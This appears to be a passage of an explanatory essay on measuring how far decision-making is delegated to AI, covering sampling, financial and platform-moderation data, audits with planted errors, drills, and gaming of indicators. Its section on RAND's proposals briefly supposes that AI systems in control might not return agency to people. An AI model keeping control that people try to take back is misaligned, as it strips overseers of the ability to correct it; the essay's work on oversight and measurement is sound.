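Decisions from the same organisation also tend to resemble one another, so each extra one adds less information. If the correlation between decisions at the same bank were a modest 0.05, then 1,100 decisions from ten banks would be as informative as about 170 independent ones. The same number of decisions taken from 110 banks, ten from each, would be as informative as about 760 independent ones.

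Auditors should sample high-stakes decisions separately. If one decision in a thousand is high-stakes, a random sample of 1,100 will contain only about one. Some kinds of decision are so rare that auditors should study every case. If a country's firms close sixty large plants a year, auditors could investigate all sixty closures.

Auditors couldn't randomize real plant closures, so they would have to reconstruct who proposed each option, who dropped the alternatives, and whether the board looked beyond the AI's analysis. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper about building an AI model of the same name, does something similar with 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the project. AI made between 16.9% and 55.4% of the proposals but only 6.1% to 9.2% of the final choices. A tracker that recorded only final choices would have missed most of the AI's part in setting the agenda. The participants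 may have overstated how often the final choice was theirs, so auditors should check accounts like these against the logs.

### What existing trackers count

A few people have already tried to track gradual disempowerment directly. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, along with related news. One of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* also started the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, which collects events such as Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Both projects help spot new kinds of delegation. But a collection of events doesn't show how often delegation happens, since the number of stories could double just because journalists became more interested. Diella's title also shows little about how many decisions it settles.

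Some studies on other topics come closer to measuring who decides. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) classified 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 American and Indian users sent to ChatGPT and Gemini. It sorted conversations about financial services into three levels of "decision authority". AI informed the user in 63.5% of the American conversations, shaped a decision in 58.6% and acted for the user in 0.3%. The figures overlap because one conversation can have several purposes.

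The 0.3% probably understates how much financial judgment people delegate, because the scale that Bilal and colleagues use mostly separates advice from execution. They put "Transfer £500 to John via PayPal" at the highest level, although the user has already decided everything. "Best mortgage for me?" goes in the middle level, which probably includes delegated judgment, since the user might simply take the mortgage that the AI names. Top-level examples were also so rare that most of those used to train the classifier were synthetic.

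British financial regulators ask firms directly about AI autonomy, and their fourth and latest survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, 80% of the firms use AI agents but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the survey, so the 2% is probably two firms, and two more would double it. Because the firms described their own arrangements, their answers are better evidence of formal authority than of real authority. Only 24% said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from outside suppliers, so many may not know how much those systems decide.

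The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also reports a figure of 2%, but that is the share of AI uses in which decisions were fully autonomous, whereas the later figure is a share of firms. The matching figures therefore don't show that autonomy stayed the same. Firms in the 2024 survey also rated how much each use mattered to them, and they rated 62% of uses as low. If the regulators reported autonomy separately for each rating, they would have something close to separate series by stakes, though these would be the stakes for the firms rather than for their customers.

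The largest count comes from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a reason whenever they remove or restrict what someone has posted, and to file a record of the decision. In six months, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion of these records in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* and marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

This is the car maker's problem on a much larger scale. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million records from the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025. Even allowing for the different periods, social media probably accounts for a minority of the database. Most of the other records are about products, and Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions a month. The 43% therefore depends more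 on who removes shopping listings than on who removes political posts. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) analysed 439 million records from eight platforms and found that most of the decisions were automated.

Requiring platforms by law to report hasn't made the data reliable either. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms, and X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days. The researchers also cite earlier work showing contradictions on the question that matters most here, whether decisions were fully automated. X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of purely automated moderation in their published reports, but their database records listed the corresponding decisions as not fully automated.

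The EU also collects data on reversals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Users can therefore sometimes get a decision changed, which few other sectors could document on this scale. But people didn't necessarily take those decisions back from AI, since a platform could let another automated system handle the appeals.

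### Which uses need which evidence?

How good an indicator needs to be depends on its use. The table lists four possible uses, starting with the least demanding.

| Use | What the evidence has to show | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing audits | Places with high scores contain more delegated judgment than other places | Probably, with existing scores and records |
| Describing trends | Repeated samples of the same decisions, tested in the same way | In a few sectors, if someone pays for the audits |
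| Early warning | The indicator rises while people can still take the decisions back | Not yet |
| Triggering rules | All of the above, plus a defensible threshold and resistance to gaming | Perhaps for single systems, but not for an economy |

Suppose 1,000 public agencies use AI to make decisions, and 20 of them are about to lose the ability to manage without it. An indicator flags 80% of those 20 and 10% of the others, which makes 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. This would help an audit office choose which agencies to visit, because only about one in fifty random visits would find an agency in trouble. But if a law forced every flagged agency to switch off its AI, about six in seven of those agencies would have to do so because of a false flag.

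It is hard to test whether the indicator gives early warning, because nobody has watched a society go through gradual disempowerment. Researchers could instead study organisations that tried to take decisions back, as Ford did with its quality checks. If high values of d had predicted which organisations would struggle to do so, that would be some evidence that the warning is useful. For the slow loss of expertise, the number of juniors in training would probably be a better early sign than d.

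Rules need a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" among the open research questions. Moon and Boudreaux define an end state, in which one minimal coalition decides everything, but we can't tell from that definition how close to the end state is too close. The same value of D, such as 40%, might be harmless in Country B but disastrous in a country without elections.

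Thresholds for a single system are easier to defend. For example, a benefits office could require a second reviewer whenever its staff catch fewer than 80% of planted errors. The 80% would still be a judgment call, but the office could work out how many wrongly refused claims it implies and what a second reviewer would cost.

### RAND's proposals

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. These levels would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the makeup of decisive coalitions as a dimension of AI risk.

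The wording of the minimum matters a great deal. On the committee of three people and two copies of the same AI, requiring a person in every winning coalition still lets the AI pair decide 75% of votes if the people vote at random. If a proposal instead needs a majority of the committee and the support of at least two people, the AI pair can't pass anything that most of the people oppose. It can still block a proposal that exactly two people support, so it decides 37.5% of votes, half as many as under the weaker rule.

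Boudreaux told RAND that he and Moon are also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These could show, for example, that people follow a new model's suggestions more readily than the previous model's. But a bank and a hospital can use the same model in different ways, so an audit of the model couldn't replace audits of the organizations that use it.

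Another recommendation is that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, for example by running a drill. Suppose a benefits office normally decides 1,000 claims a day with AI, and its ten officers work without it for a day. They decide 15 claims each, or 150 in total, which is 15% of the usual number. At that rate, the backlog after ten working days without the system would be 8,500 claims. To keep up, the office would need 57 more officers, and it could check how long hiring and training them would take.

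The benefits office might not need to restore everything. In the *Atria Dawn* project, participants thought about a third of the AI-assisted tasks they had completed would have been infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources. An organisation that depends on AI to that extent could still keep enough trained people to make its most important decisions. For the office, 150 claims a day might be enough to cover every case in which someone could lose their home. The drill should therefore measure both how many claims officers get through and how well they decide those cases.

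Drills can't test everything that might make the loss permanent. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not get their agency back: AI systems in control might not return it, people might lack the skills, and removing the systems might be too costly and complex. A drill tests skills well and cost partially, but it can't test whether the systems, or the people who benefit from them, would allow a permanent change.

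### Gaming, costs and who could demand the data

Once an indicator has consequences, organisations will try to improve their scores. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies may have strong incentives to hand authority to AI regardless of the law's intent or even its wording. The simplest trick is to keep a nominal approver. If a law required a person to approve every loan, a bank could employ someone to approve 2,000 a day, which leaves about 14 seconds for each.

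Firms could also manipulate the counts. If the car maker started recording 4,000 trivial decisions by its staff, such as which refund email to answer first, and gave each a stakes weight of 1, the unweighted share would drop from 84% to 18% and D from 19% to 12.5%. It could also split the plant closure into fifty smaller decisions, such as cancelling a shift or dropping a supplier, so that none of them appeared in the high-stakes series. Regulators could make this harder by choosing the classes themselves and defining them by their results, so that fifty steps that close a plant count as one closure.

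Planted errors are the best defence against reviewers who approve work without really checking it, and some American regulators already use similar tests. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to process test samples without being told the correct results, and can face sanctions if they don't take part. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that oversight can also fail because of an institution's incentives, such as when staff notice a problem but do nothing because they fear liability. Auditors should therefore check whether anyone acted on the planted errors that reviewers caught.

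These audits would take a lot of labor. If each audited decision takes two hours, a sample of 1,100 takes 2,200 hours. Auditing fifty classes of decision twice a year would need about 120 full-time auditors, and several times as many if the audits relied on coin flips. Disclosure also carries risks. A bank that published how few bad payments its reviewers catch would be helping fraudsters, and a hospital couldn't release its cases without exposing patients. Regulators could collect the details confidentially and publish only totals, but totals can hide a single department in which AI decides everything.

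Different authorities could demand different parts of the data. The European Commission already collects records from platforms and could ask them to report whether a reviewer had time to look at each post. Banking supervisors can inspect loan files, and parliaments can order audits of ministries and benefits offices. For AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre to write a reporting standard, because they doubt voluntary disclosure will be enough. But no regulator has an obvious reason to examine how an ordinary manufacturer decides to close a plant. Statistical offices can often require firms to answer surveys, but a survey would mostly record that the board decided. The first usable indicators would therefore probably cover platforms, banks and government offices. Major corporate decisions, which are at the top of Kulveit and colleagues' list, might be among the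 last that anyone could measure.
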